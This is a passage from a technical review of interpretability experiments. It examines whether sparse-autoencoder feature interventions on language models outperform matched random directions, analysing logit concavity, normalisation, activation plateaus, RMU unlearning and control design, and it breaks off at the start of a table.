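Lee and colleagues argue that those shared features aren't generic markers of personal data. In layer 8 of Llama, the shared feature is about equally active on all four kinds of data, but it lowers names by 4.57 and the others by about 1.96, which they say a generic marker wouldn't do. However, names may simply be easier to disrupt, since random directions in layer 20 of Gemma also affect names most.

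Circular selection should favour the chosen features, so it can't by itself explain why they do worse than random directions. But it may have excluded weaker features that were more specific to personal data, so we can't tell from the study how many such features the dictionaries contain. Choosing features by a score that doesn't measure their effect is also risky. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares one such score with the measured effect of steering and finds that the two had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting. A better test might rank candidate features by how much each one outperforms a random steering vector of the same size.

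### The mediation follow-up

Lee and colleagues then tried selecting features without using log-probability. For each case, they took the five features most often active at the token just before the personal data, which gave 180 candidates. They tested each candidate on 50 pairs of texts, or 9,000 runs in total, using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one component.

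Each pair consists of a text $x_1$ containing the original value $y$ and a text $x_0$ in which another value replaces it. The total effect is the difference in the log-probability of $y$, and $\mathrm{NIE}_f$ is what remains of it after the experimenters set feature $f$ to zero:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{lp}(y \mid x_1) - \mathrm{lp}(y \mid x_0), \qquad \mathrm{NIE}_f = \mathrm{lp}(y \mid x_1, f{=}0) - \mathrm{lp}(y \mid x_0)$$

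They compute $\mathrm{NIE}_{\mathrm{rand}}$ the same way, using a random direction of matched size. If $\mathrm{NIE}_f / \mathrm{NIE}_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is between 0.5 and 2, they call the candidate indistinguishable from random. After they dropped the groups with a negligible total effect, 146 of the remaining 150 candidates (97.3%) were indistinguishable from random.

In the main experiment, random directions often suppressed the answer strongly. Here, neither the features nor the random directions usually do much, so almost the whole effect remains in both conditions and the ratio of the remaining effects is close to 1. For email addresses in Gemma, the total effect is 2.580. On average, 2.504 remains after removing a candidate feature and 2.574 after a random push. The features removed more than ten times as much as the random directions (0.076 versus 0.006), but the ratio of what remains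 is 0.97. If the random direction does nothing, a feature that lowers the effect has to remove more than half of it to count as distinguishable. The 97.3% mostly shows that a single feature at a single token rarely removes that much.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the analysis works and that the difficulty is finding good candidates. They point out that all four exceptions concern names in Gemma, where the positive total effect suggests that the model had memorised something. But the total effect for email addresses is about four to six times as large in all three models, and the analysis singled out no candidates for them.

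### Was there any private data to suppress?

A more basic problem with calling the total effect a sign of memorisation is that the models can't have memorised these patients' details from the notes. Lee and colleagues checked that none of the names, IDs, phone numbers or email addresses in their evaluation appeared in the fine-tuning data.

The large effect for email addresses must instead come from later in the value, after the first token. The text before the personal data is identical in $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the model gives the first token of the original value the same probability in both. After that, the model can use the part of the value it has already read, and the end of an email address is easier to predict from its own beginning than from the beginning of a different address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of confusion in *Revisiting PII Leakage with a Cue-Controlled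 Memorization Framework*, arguing that a test of memorisation is valid only if the model can't reconstruct the data from cues in the prompt.

The main experiment has the same limitation. It measures how likely a model is to write a plausible name or phone number, so the feature that passed may suppress patients' names in general. The comparison with random directions is still informative because it tests whether one direction lowers a token's probability more than another, whatever the source of that probability. But if the models hadn't memorised the data, no feature could represent a memory of it, and we would expect a low pass rate even if SAE features can isolate memorised data.

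For that reason, the study doesn't show that the features Frikha and colleagues used were no better than random. Their model did reproduce real addresses. They also chose features by activation strength, removed up to 2,000 at once and counted actual leaks. Lee and colleagues instead chose single features by log-probability, a procedure they describe as standard in this line of work. The steady benchmark scores are some evidence that the Enron intervention didn't broadly damage the model, although multiple-choice questions don't test whether it can still write an email address. A random control on the Enron model would help show whether the chosen features do better than random ones, but it would have to remove features that are active on the prompts.

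## Why does an arbitrary perturbation lower the original answer?

Random features removed the original answer in most of Birardi and Paulo's swaps. Several effects could cause this even if the features had nothing to do with the answer. Some follow from the arithmetic of logits and probabilities, and researchers have measured others, mostly in small models and without swaps. The effects also differ in what they change. For example, one lowers a token's log-probability without changing its logit on average, while another makes a token much less likely but leaves it ranked first.

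### Removing an answer takes less than installing one

Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that removing an answer requires damaging enough of the computation behind it (coverage), while producing one requires features that encode it (specificity).

There is independent evidence that few random features are specific enough to install an answer. Arad and colleagues amplified 100 randomly sampled SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They scored each feature by how much it raised the probability of the tokens its decoder direction favours. Scores in the first half of the layers were near zero, and about 60% of all the features scored below 0.01 on a scale that runs up to about 1. Most features therefore don't promote even the words they point towards, and a random set that promotes "Saint" would be a rare accident. (Birardi and Paulo use a CLT, whose features also write to later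 layers, so the proportion may differ there.)

The coverage half of the explanation is weaker because it wrongly assumes that a multiplier of −2 turns each feature off, so that any set covering the source circuit will remove the answer. A multiplier of −2 reverses a feature's contribution, so later layers receive the opposite of the original signal, which may do more damage than turning the feature off.

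The random sets also exclude the labelled features, so they can't cover that part of the source circuit. They must disrupt the answer in some other way, perhaps by disturbing the input to later layers.

The amplified features may cause much of that disturbance. Suppose all features have the same recorded activation $a$ and their decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors. In the Indiana–Minnesota configuration with 282 features, the 200 ablated features add a vector of length $2a\sqrt{200} \approx 28a$. The 82 amplified features add a vector of length $20a\sqrt{82} \approx 181a$, more than six times as long. Real activations vary and directions overlap, so this is only a rough guide.

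Birardi and Paulo's KL measurements seem to suggest a larger role for ablation. Their linear fit for this pair still gives 6.2 nats when extended to zero amplification, about half the value at a multiplier of 20. However, the fit uses only three multipliers, and the lowest is 5. Across their ten fitted pairs, the value at zero tends to be lower when the swap ablates more features (a correlation of −0.63), which is the opposite of what we would expect if this value measured the damage from ablation. Running the ablation and the amplification separately would answer the question more directly.

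Ablating labelled features doesn't always remove the answer either. In a swap from *Girl with a Pearl Earring* to *Guernica*, Birardi and Paulo ablated 88 features and amplified 195. "Johannes", Vermeer's first name, still reached a probability of about 50% at the third generated token, while "Pablo" never got above about 5%.

### The leading token can only lose its place

The source answer usually starts as the model's most likely next token. From there, a perturbation that shuffles the logits can only leave it in first place or lower its rank. The rank measure in the private-data study by Lee and colleagues has the same property.

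To see how much this matters, suppose the source answer leads a single rival by 2 logits, and a perturbation adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each. The difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, so the rival overtakes with probability

$$P\!\left(Z > \frac{2}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.24$$

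where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution. Now suppose there are $N$ such rivals, all starting 2 logits behind. The probability that at least one of them overtakes is

$$P_{\text{displaced}} = 1 - \int \varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+1)^N\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $z$ is the source answer's own noise divided by 2. By symmetry, each rival takes first place in $1/N$ of these cases.

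| Number of equal rivals | Source answer loses first place | One named rival takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 68% | 6.8% |
| 49 | 87% | 1.8% |

The last row corresponds to a state capital competing with the 49 others. Its results are similar to those of Birardi and Paulo's random swaps in the USA domain, where the source answer disappeared in 83% of runs and the target appeared in less than 5%. The agreement is partly luck, because the lead and the noise are made-up values, but the row shows that noise alone can produce an asymmetry of this size.

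A real model has a much larger vocabulary, and the alternative answers don't start with equal scores. A target that starts with a much lower score than the other alternatives will replace the original answer in less than $1/N$ of the displacements. The noise also isn't independent across answers, since a perturbation that raises the score of one state capital may raise several others.

Birardi and Paulo's data fit this account. In 69 to 89% of the random swaps, depending on the domain, the target's logit overtook the source's at some point in the ten generated tokens. Yet the target's median rank was between 196 and 566, so many other tokens had also overtaken the source. These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the source answer is not a natural continuation at most of the ten positions and can fall behind there without any disruption.

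At the first generated token, random sets in the USA domain raised the target logit, lowered the source logit and put the target ahead in 15.3% of pairs, compared with 8.9% for the labelled sets at the default strength. This comparison favours the random sets, which are the best of three draws with their strength tuned. Even so, fewer than 1% of these pairs counted as hits, so a target that overtakes the source answer usually still isn't the model's answer.

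### Noise lowers log-probability on average

Random noise also lowers a token's average log-probability, even if it leaves the token's average logit unchanged. A token's log-probability is its logit minus $\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$, and this second term is convex in the logits. Raising another token's logit increases this term by more than lowering that logit by the same amount decreases it. Log-probability is therefore concave in the logits, so zero-mean noise can only lower its average or leave it unchanged.

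For small noise, the size of the loss follows from the second derivatives. The second derivative of $\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$ with respect to $\ell_k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)$. Suppose a perturbation adds independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every logit. The first-order terms and the cross terms then average out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \log p_t] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

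If four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.42, so at a variance of 1 the expected fall is $0.58/2 = 0.29$ nats. Lee and colleagues set their threshold for suppression at a fall of 0.3, which noise of about one logit would almost meet in this example.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so every token's log-probability falls by the same amount on average. This can happen even though the probabilities must still sum to 1, because a token's average log-probability can fall while its average probability stays the same. Suppose a token's probability moves from 0.10 to either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal chances. Its average probability is still 0.10, but its average log-probability falls by about 0.83 nats, because the drop to 0.01 is larger on a log scale than the rise to 0.19.

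The effect is small when the model is confident. In the earlier three-token example, where "Indianapolis" has a probability of 94%, the expected loss is about 0.06 nats at a variance of 1. The effect also depends on the logits moving by different amounts, since noise that shifted them all equally would change no probability.

For normally distributed noise of any size, concavity can lower the average log-probability by at most $\sigma^2/2$. In layer 20 of Gemma, random directions lowered the average log-probability of patients' names by 7.5. Concavity alone could explain this only if the noise in the logits had a variance of at least 15, or a standard deviation of nearly 4. If the variance was smaller, the random directions must also have lowered the names' own logits on average.

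The assumption of zero-mean noise is reasonable for isotropic directions, at least for small pushes. Any direction is as likely as its opposite, so their first-order effects cancel over many draws. They may not cancel over three draws, the number Lee and colleagues averaged. This may be why random directions raised the log-probability of email addresses in one of their Qwen cases. Random features differ from isotropic directions because an experimenter who amplifies them adds their decoder directions and never subtracts them, so their average effect could favour some tokens over others.

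An experimenter can look for the concavity effect by recording raw logits alongside log-probabilities. In 38.7% of Birardi and Paulo's random USA pairs, the logits of the source and the target both fell, and the source's logit remained higher. Concavity can't explain a systematic fall in raw logits. A common shift in all the logits could explain it, and would leave every probability unchanged.

### Normalisation shrinks the original signal

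Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before the unembedding, and do the same to the input of each attention block and MLP. Suppose an intervention adds a vector $v$ that is at right angles to the activation $x$ and $r$ times as long. The sum has length $\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so after rescaling, the original component is only

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

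times its former size. With $r = 1$ it keeps 71% of its length, with $r = 2$ it keeps 45%, and with $r = 5$ it keeps 20%. Nearly any random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is close to a right angle with the activation, so the calculation applies to almost any arbitrary push.

Shrinkage alone can't change which token has the highest logit. If $v$ has no effect of its own on the logits and the model adds no constant terms, shrinkage multiplies every logit by the same positive number $s$, so their order stays the same and the gaps between them get smaller.

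The source answer can nevertheless lose most of its probability. Suppose it has a logit of 20 and 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of 5, which gives it a probability of 97%. With $r = 2$, the logits become about 8.9 and 2.2, and its probability drops to 0.8%. This 4.8-nat fall in log-probability would look like strong suppression, but the source answer is still by far the most likely token, so a model that always chose the most likely token would give the same answer.

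Birardi and Paulo generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which divides the logits by 0.3 before the softmax. In the example, this brings the source answer's probability back above 99.99%. Shrinkage alone therefore probably explains few of the suppressed answers in their swaps, though it could explain more in a study that measures log-probability.

Another token can overtake the original answer only if $v$ changes the logits unequally. It can do this directly, through the unembedding matrix, or by changing what later layers compute. The direct contribution is multiplied by $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which approaches 1 as $r$ grows, while the original signal shrinks towards zero. A very large perturbation just before the unembedding would therefore make the prediction depend on the direction of $v$ and hardly at all on the prompt.

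### Small pushes often do almost nothing

Models often tolerate small perturbations, although these calculations suggest that suppression should grow smoothly from the smallest one. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, by which point the component along the original activation had fallen to 77%. They call this flat region an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. The model seems to be robust around activations it produces, but not around arbitrary points.

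Later work found similar behaviour. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes large regions of the residual stream in which a model gives very similar outputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2's output distribution changed sharply only after more than 40% of the original activation was replaced. The KL curves were also step-like when the perturbation came just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct it, so some of the flatness must come from the final conversion of activations into probabilities.

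The rest arises inside the network. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from one prompt's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. For others, it changed steadily. They measured distances between logits and between intermediate activations, so the softmax can't have caused these plateaus.

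The plateaus became flatter with every layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed them, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without its normalisation layers had nearly identical plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim conclude that each MLP responds weakly to changes near a familiar activation and strongly to changes near the boundary between two familiar activations, and that these responses build up over the layers.

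This would explain why random features sometimes leave a token unchanged, and why a somewhat stronger perturbation of the same kind can abruptly remove it. MLPs may dampen CLT swaps less, because Birardi and Paulo add features' contributions at many layers, and those added near the end of the network pass through few remaining MLPs.

Heimersheim and Mendel suspect that plateaus reflect error correction. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, every active feature interferes slightly with others, and the model must suppress that interference. A commenter on their post objected that a simpler explanation is enough. A model that behaves correctly on ordinary text and reads information along particular directions should tolerate small variations, whether or not it stores more features than dimensions. The swap results don't depend on which explanation is right.

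### Do meaningful directions leave the plateau sooner?

If the model suppresses interference, a push along a real feature should change its output at a lower strength than a random push. Heimersheim and Mendel initially found a similar effect in GPT-2, where pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one with matching mean and covariance. Heimersheim later added a note that he had become less confident in the finding.

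The comparison was flawed because a push from activation $x$ towards activation $y$ follows the direction $y - x$, which subtracts the original activation as well as adding a new one. Lee and Heimersheim replaced $y - x$ with the difference between two other activations and repeated the test in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens. The directions that left out the original activation had less effect, and those built from real activations had about the same effect as those built from artificial ones. Much of the apparent sensitivity had come from subtracting the original activation.

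The same problem could affect a feature swap. The ablation step subtracts features that are active on the prompt, which may suppress the answer more than a perturbation of the same norm along inactive features, regardless of what either set of features represents.

Whether a feature direction has a larger effect than a random one also depends on how the random direction is chosen. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiment, perturbations along inactive SAE features had larger effects than isotropic perturbations of the same length. Whether they also had larger effects than differences between artificial activations with a realistic covariance depended on the dictionary. Features from dictionaries that use fewer active features per token had larger effects, and some of them fell below the covariance-matched baseline. In GPT-2, then, the advantage of SAE features can shrink or disappear when the random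 directions resemble the model's normal activity.

### Large pushes replace the signal

Research on unlearning shows the effect of replacing an activation entirely with a random vector. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a model to forget a topic. It moves the model's activations on texts about that topic to a fixed vector $cu$, where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the length, while keeping activations on other texts close to their original values.

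Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyse the result by assuming that the training has worked, so that the activation is $cu + \epsilon$ with a small, normally distributed error $\epsilon$. If $g$ stands for the remaining layers and $W$ for the unembedding, a first-order approximation gives

$$\ell \approx W g(cu) + W J \epsilon$$

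where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $cu$. The first term is the same for every prompt on the topic. Whatever the model knew about the particular question can only survive in $\epsilon$, so it has almost nothing left with which to favour the right answer.

Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the logits more random and lowers the model's confidence. To test whether confidence falls, they recorded Zephyr-7B's highest logit at each of 30 generated tokens on 3,260 questions about biology and cyber security. After unlearning, the highest logits were typically lower and less spread out. The formula doesn't predict the lower values, because the maximum of $W g(cu)$ could be high or low. Their argument that a larger $c$ adds randomness is also doubtful, since $u$ stays fixed during training. The narrower spread fits better with a model that gives similar logits to every question.

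With the intervention at layer 7, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cyber questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%, because RMU also trains the model to preserve its behavior on other topics. An ordinary random perturbation involves no such training. Even with RMU, larger values of $c$ substantially reduced general performance.

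RMU's effect depended on the length of the random vector relative to that of the activation. With $c = 6.5$, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 but not in later layers, where activations were longer than the target vector. Dang and colleagues then set the target's length to a multiple of each activation's own length, which made the method effective in most layers. That multiple is the same ratio $r$ that determines how much normalisation shrinks the original signal.

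There are two reasons not to treat RMU as evidence about random perturbations in general. First, RMU replaces the activation $h$ with $cu$, a change of $cu - h$, so it removes the original activation as well as adding a random vector. Second, its random directions are similar to one another. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that each element of $u$ is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so none is negative. Two independent vectors of this kind have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas two independent isotropic vectors in a high-dimensional space have a similarity near zero.

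Labelled features can also overwhelm the model when amplified too strongly. Birardi and Paulo raised the amplification multiplier to 50, 100 and 200 on 80 swaps that had narrowly missed, and gained no hits. The KL divergence levelled off above a multiplier of about 50, and at 200 the text usually consisted mostly of one common token promoted by the amplified features. Arad and colleagues found a similar effect with a single feature for "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength it just repeated "hair". The feature still promoted its own word, so large pushes along different directions don't all produce the same text, though they all displace the original answer.

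In one labelled swap, from Indiana to Arkansas, lowering the multiplier from 20 to 5 changed the model's output from "tonode", a meaningless fragment, to the intended answer, Little Rock. Across 30 observations in the USA domain, Birardi and Paulo found no hits at a KL divergence of 12 nats or more, although the features in those swaps had been chosen for their meaning.

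## When do matched random features leave the token alone?

In four studies from 2026, matched-random controls had little or no effect on the measured outcome, while features chosen for their meaning had a clear effect. Most of these interventions were probably much gentler than the entity swaps, in which random features usually removed the source answer, and that may explain much of the difference from the entity swaps. But two of the studies also measured a token picked to suit the chosen feature, which makes any control look weaker.

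### Removing one feature at a time

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that stand for a single word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". They looked for decoder directions that point towards one token's input embedding much more than towards any other's, and used that token as the readout token. They then removed each feature's contribution ($M = -1$) wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and averaged the change in the readout token's logit.

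Each feature had up to five random controls from the same SAE. None of the controls was a single-token feature, and each had an average activation, when active, within a factor of two of the chosen feature's. Cho and colleagues measured the controls at the same positions and on the same token as the chosen feature. The table shows three of their seven combinations of model and SAE collection.

| Model and SAE collection | Median logit change, chosen | Median logit change, controls | Rank roughly kept, chosen | Rank roughly kept, controls |
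|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.0024 | −0.00006 | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.0050 | −0.00006 | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | −0.3744 | −0.0012 | 97.7% | 100.0% |

"Rank roughly kept" means that the token's rank was no worse than twice its rank before the ablation. Ranks up to five always pass. In all seven combinations, which include about 110,000 controls, at least 99.96% passed.

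That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a token that drops from 10,000th place to 19,000th still passes. In Llama, removing a chosen feature lowered the logit about 300 times as much as removing a control, yet 97.7% of the chosen features passed too. Cho and colleagues also computed the rank with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix. They applied it at the layer where they removed the feature, so the rank doesn't reflect how later layers respond. The logit changes, which they took from the model's final output, are better evidence that the controls did little.

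Even those results may have a trivial explanation, since removing a silent feature changes nothing. Cho and colleagues matched the controls on how strongly they fire when active, but they don't specify whether the controls were active at the measured positions. A randomly drawn SAE feature is silent on most tokens, so if they subtracted each control's actual activation, many of the ablations removed nothing, and the near-perfect score mostly reflects how sparse SAE features are.

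Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoided this problem by using only active controls. They looked for features whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "ice", "frozen" and "refrigeration", and drew 100 from each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. Where possible, they paired each feature with a control from the same layer that promotes no coherent group, has a decoder norm within 5% of the feature's and is active at the same position in the same prompt. This gave 51 to 99 pairs per layer.

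Liu and Deng set one feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of the token that the chosen feature promotes most. For each pair of chosen and control features, they used the prompt on which the chosen feature is most active, cut off at the token where it peaks. The median absolute change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.125 for the controls. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs.

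These controls did remove something, though perhaps much less than the chosen features did. Liu and Deng describe matching the norm of the decoder direction, but not the activation. The chosen feature is at its peak activation on the prompt, while the control only has to be active. For Gemma they used GemmaScope, whose decoder directions all have length 1, according to Cho and colleagues. If so, matching on the norm ruled out almost no features there.

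The median KL divergences were 0.02 to 0.38 nats for the chosen features and 0.0001 to 0.005 nats for the controls. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, so a difference in size alone could explain the gap if the chosen features contributed about 4 to 11 times as much as the controls in Llama and about 11 to 28 times as much in Gemma. Such ratios don't seem impossible for a feature at its peak, so the experiment can't establish how much of the difference comes from meaning.

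### Groups of features and what the model writes

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured a behaviour instead of a token. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while amplifying a feature for an unrelated topic, such as body positions. The model usually drifted off topic, but occasionally it wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. A second language model scored each attempt, and in 3.8% of 4,877 responses the model started again and improved on its first attempt.

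To find features involved in self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues paired the model's unsteered answers with the right and the wrong questions, and picked 26 features whose activation differed between the two. Clamping all 26 to zero during steering reduced the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Clamping random features that were active about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error.

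The effect of the chosen features is modest, about 48 fewer successful corrections in nearly 4,900 responses. If the responses were independent, the 95% margin on the one-point fall would be about 0.7 points either way. A second test makes the effect more convincing, because the same ablation lowered the rate by 30 to 45% on 20 new prompts. The control is also fairer than those in the single-feature studies. Its features were active about as often as the chosen ones, so clamping them should have removed a similar amount. Also, nobody chose the outcome based on where a decoder direction points.

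Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used amplification. They compared slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "fire" and "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian. Ten features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT were among the hundred most associated with slang in all three languages. They averaged the ten decoder directions, scaled the result to a vector $v$ of length 1 and added it at every generated token:

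$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the length of the push directly, regardless of the features' activations. Kialy and colleagues tried six values from −150 to 100 on 20 sentence openings in nine languages. A language model rated each completion's formality. The correlation between $\alpha$ and formality was between −0.33 and −0.51 in every language, including six that were not used to choose the features. Kialy and colleagues report that random features did not produce this shift.

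That result is weak evidence about whether the random features left individual tokens unchanged. A random push could change half the words in a sentence without making it more or less formal. The correlation also uses the sign of $\alpha$, while generic disruption depends mostly on its size. If pushes of −100 and 100 both garbled the text and lowered its formality score equally, they would add nothing to the correlation. The study shows that random features are a poor way to produce a specific change, as do the low random hit rates in the swaps.

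### How much smaller were the pushes?

Removing one active feature is a small change compared with an entity swap. Under the earlier simplification, with equal activations $a$ and orthogonal unit directions, the Indiana–Minnesota swap moves the model's activation by about $183a$. Removing one feature moves it by $a$, and removing 26 at once moves it by $a\sqrt{26} \approx 5a$.

The KL divergences differ even more. Liu and Deng's controls moved the next-token distribution by a median of at most 0.005 nats, whereas Birardi and Paulo's fit gives about 12.5 nats for that swap, at least 2,500 times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models and dictionaries differ.

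Activation plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that models tolerate small perturbations. If so, a single removal would usually keep the activation on the plateau, while a swap would move it far beyond. Random features would then be harmless in one experiment and destructive in the other, even though what they represent is no different.

The experiments by McKenzie and colleagues contain something close to this contrast. They drew their steering features at random from those that the prompt did not activate, and amplified each one until the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Unsteered answers from the models they tested averaged 88 to 92. Strongly amplifying a random feature therefore lowered scores sharply, while clamping random features to zero made no detectable difference to self-correction. This isn't a clean comparison of doses, because one intervention adds features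 and the other removes them, and the outcomes differ too.

Cho and colleagues also found larger effects where each feature probably carried more of the activation. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared SAEs that fix the number of active features per token. Removing a single-token feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features, but by only 0.036 with 100. SAEs that let this number vary showed no such trend. Both results concern chosen features, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

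However, the number of features is a poor measure of how strong an intervention is. In the private-data study by Lee and colleagues, random pushes scaled to a single feature's contribution had a large effect in one layer of Gemma and almost none in one layer of Llama. The effect presumably depends on the push's length relative to the activation it changes, and on how many positions and layers it acts over.

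The dose explanation is still inferred from comparing different studies. None of them tested the same random features on the same prompts while increasing the strength from a single removal to a full swap. The studies also measured different kinds of tokens. Birardi and Paulo measured suppression of the model's original answer, which usually starts as the top prediction. Cho and colleagues often measured how likely the model was to repeat a word it had just read, since a feature for "Manhattan" in an early layer is active when the model has just read "Manhattan". Such a token is rarely the top prediction, and noise can raise it as easily as lower it, so the average change could be close to zero even under a fairly strong perturbation.

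### The readout token was chosen for one side

The most serious objection to both single-feature studies is that the experimenters chose the readout token because the meaningful feature points towards it. A control that promotes "Tuesday" would look inert if they measured only "frozen".

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If we ignore normalisation and the later layers, removing a feature with activation $z$ and decoder direction $d$ changes the logit of token $t$ by $-z\,d \cdot u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. Liu and Deng measured the token for which the chosen feature's $d \cdot u_t$ is largest. Suppose that neither the chosen feature nor the control means anything, and that the values of $d \cdot u_t$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The largest draw is typically about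 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The control's value for the same token is an ordinary draw, with a median absolute value of 0.67 standard deviations. With equal activations, the chosen feature would change the token's logit about 6.5 times as much as the control and would have the larger effect in practically every pair.

The win rate of 88 to 100% is weak evidence that the chosen features are special. The effect sizes are better evidence, because the median change for the chosen features was 11 to 228 times that for the controls. The lowest ratio, at layer 16 of Llama, is still above 6.5, but a chosen feature less than twice as active as its control would be enough to explain the remaining difference there.

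The KL divergence answers part of the objection because it doesn't depend on the choice of token. It would have risen if removing a control had strongly affected some other token that the model was likely to write, but it stayed at or below 0.005 nats. It could still miss a large change in the logit of a very unlikely token, or a feature's effect on later positions. In a separate experiment, Liu and Deng identified features that attract attention from later tokens, and they kept the full prompt for that test so that those tokens were present. In the logit test, the prompt stops at the measured position, so a control of that kind would appear inert regardless of its usual effect on later tokens.

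Cho and colleagues tested the objection more directly. For nine layers, they replaced the random controls with the five features that pointed most nearly towards the readout token without being single-token features themselves. In Llama, these controls lowered the token's logit substantially:

| Llama-3.1-8B layer | Mean logit change, chosen features | Mean logit change, aligned controls | Controls as a share of chosen |
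|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 | 69% |
| 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 | 43% |
| 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 | 35% |
| 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 | 54% |

The controls did this even though they were much less aligned with the token than the chosen features were, with a typical gap in cosine similarity of 0.51. So in Llama, much of the random features' apparent lack of effect seems to depend on which direction they point.

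In Gemma-2-2B, the typical gap was smaller, at 0.18, but the aligned controls did very little in three of the five layers tested. In layer 24, they lowered the logit by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.475 for the chosen features. Among 315 controls whose alignment closely matched that of a chosen feature, the median change was almost zero. Alignment alone therefore doesn't explain the effect in Gemma, unless these controls were also mostly inactive at the measured positions. Across both models, the chosen features did significantly better than the aligned controls in eight of the nine layers.

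### What a symmetric test would measure

A fairer test would give the control a readout token of its own, picked by the same rule. Let $f$ be the chosen feature and $c$ the control, both active at the same position, and let $t_f$ and $t_c$ be the tokens they promote most. Write $\Delta(x, t)$ for the fall in the logit of token $t$ when the experimenter removes feature $x$. Four numbers are then of interest:

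| | Readout token $t_f$ | Readout token $t_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $f$ | $\Delta(f, t_f)$ | $\Delta(f, t_c)$ |
| Remove $c$ | $\Delta(c, t_f)$ | $\Delta(c, t_c)$ |

Both studies compare only the two numbers in the left column. The comparison relevant to meaning is between $\Delta(f, t_f)$ and $\Delta(c, t_c)$, with contributions of equal size. If these are about the same, the chosen feature has no more influence over its token than an arbitrary feature has over its own, even if each has almost none over the other's. They would be equal on average in the calculation with meaningless directions. The other two numbers, $\Delta(f, t_c)$ and $\Delta(c, t_f)$, estimate how much removing a feature disturbs tokens it doesn't promote.

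Experimenters could also measure a third readout token, the one the model ranks first before any intervention. Neither feature determines which token this is, so measuring it would connect these experiments to the swaps. They could remove $f$ and $c$ separately, then increase the multiplier in steps and add further features of each kind. If the dose explanation is right, the random features should displace the top-ranked token only once the intervention is large enough, even if they never produce any particular new answer.

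## Which properties should the random features share with the chosen ones?

Each property that the random features share with the chosen ones rules out one alternative explanation. For example, drawing both sets from the same layers rules out a difference in layers as the explanation for the result, but not a difference in size.

Several of the properties that researchers match appear in the additive rule. Applied to a set of features $S$, the rule changes the activation on token $t$ by

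$$\Delta h_t = M \sum_{j \in S} z_{j,t}\, d_j$$

The number of features is the number of terms in the sum. The activation $z_{j,t}$ and the norm of the decoder direction $d_j$ determine the size of each term, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. Layer and influence on the output instead affect how strongly the model responds to a change of a given size.

| Property matched | Explanation removed | What stays unmatched |
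|---|---|---|
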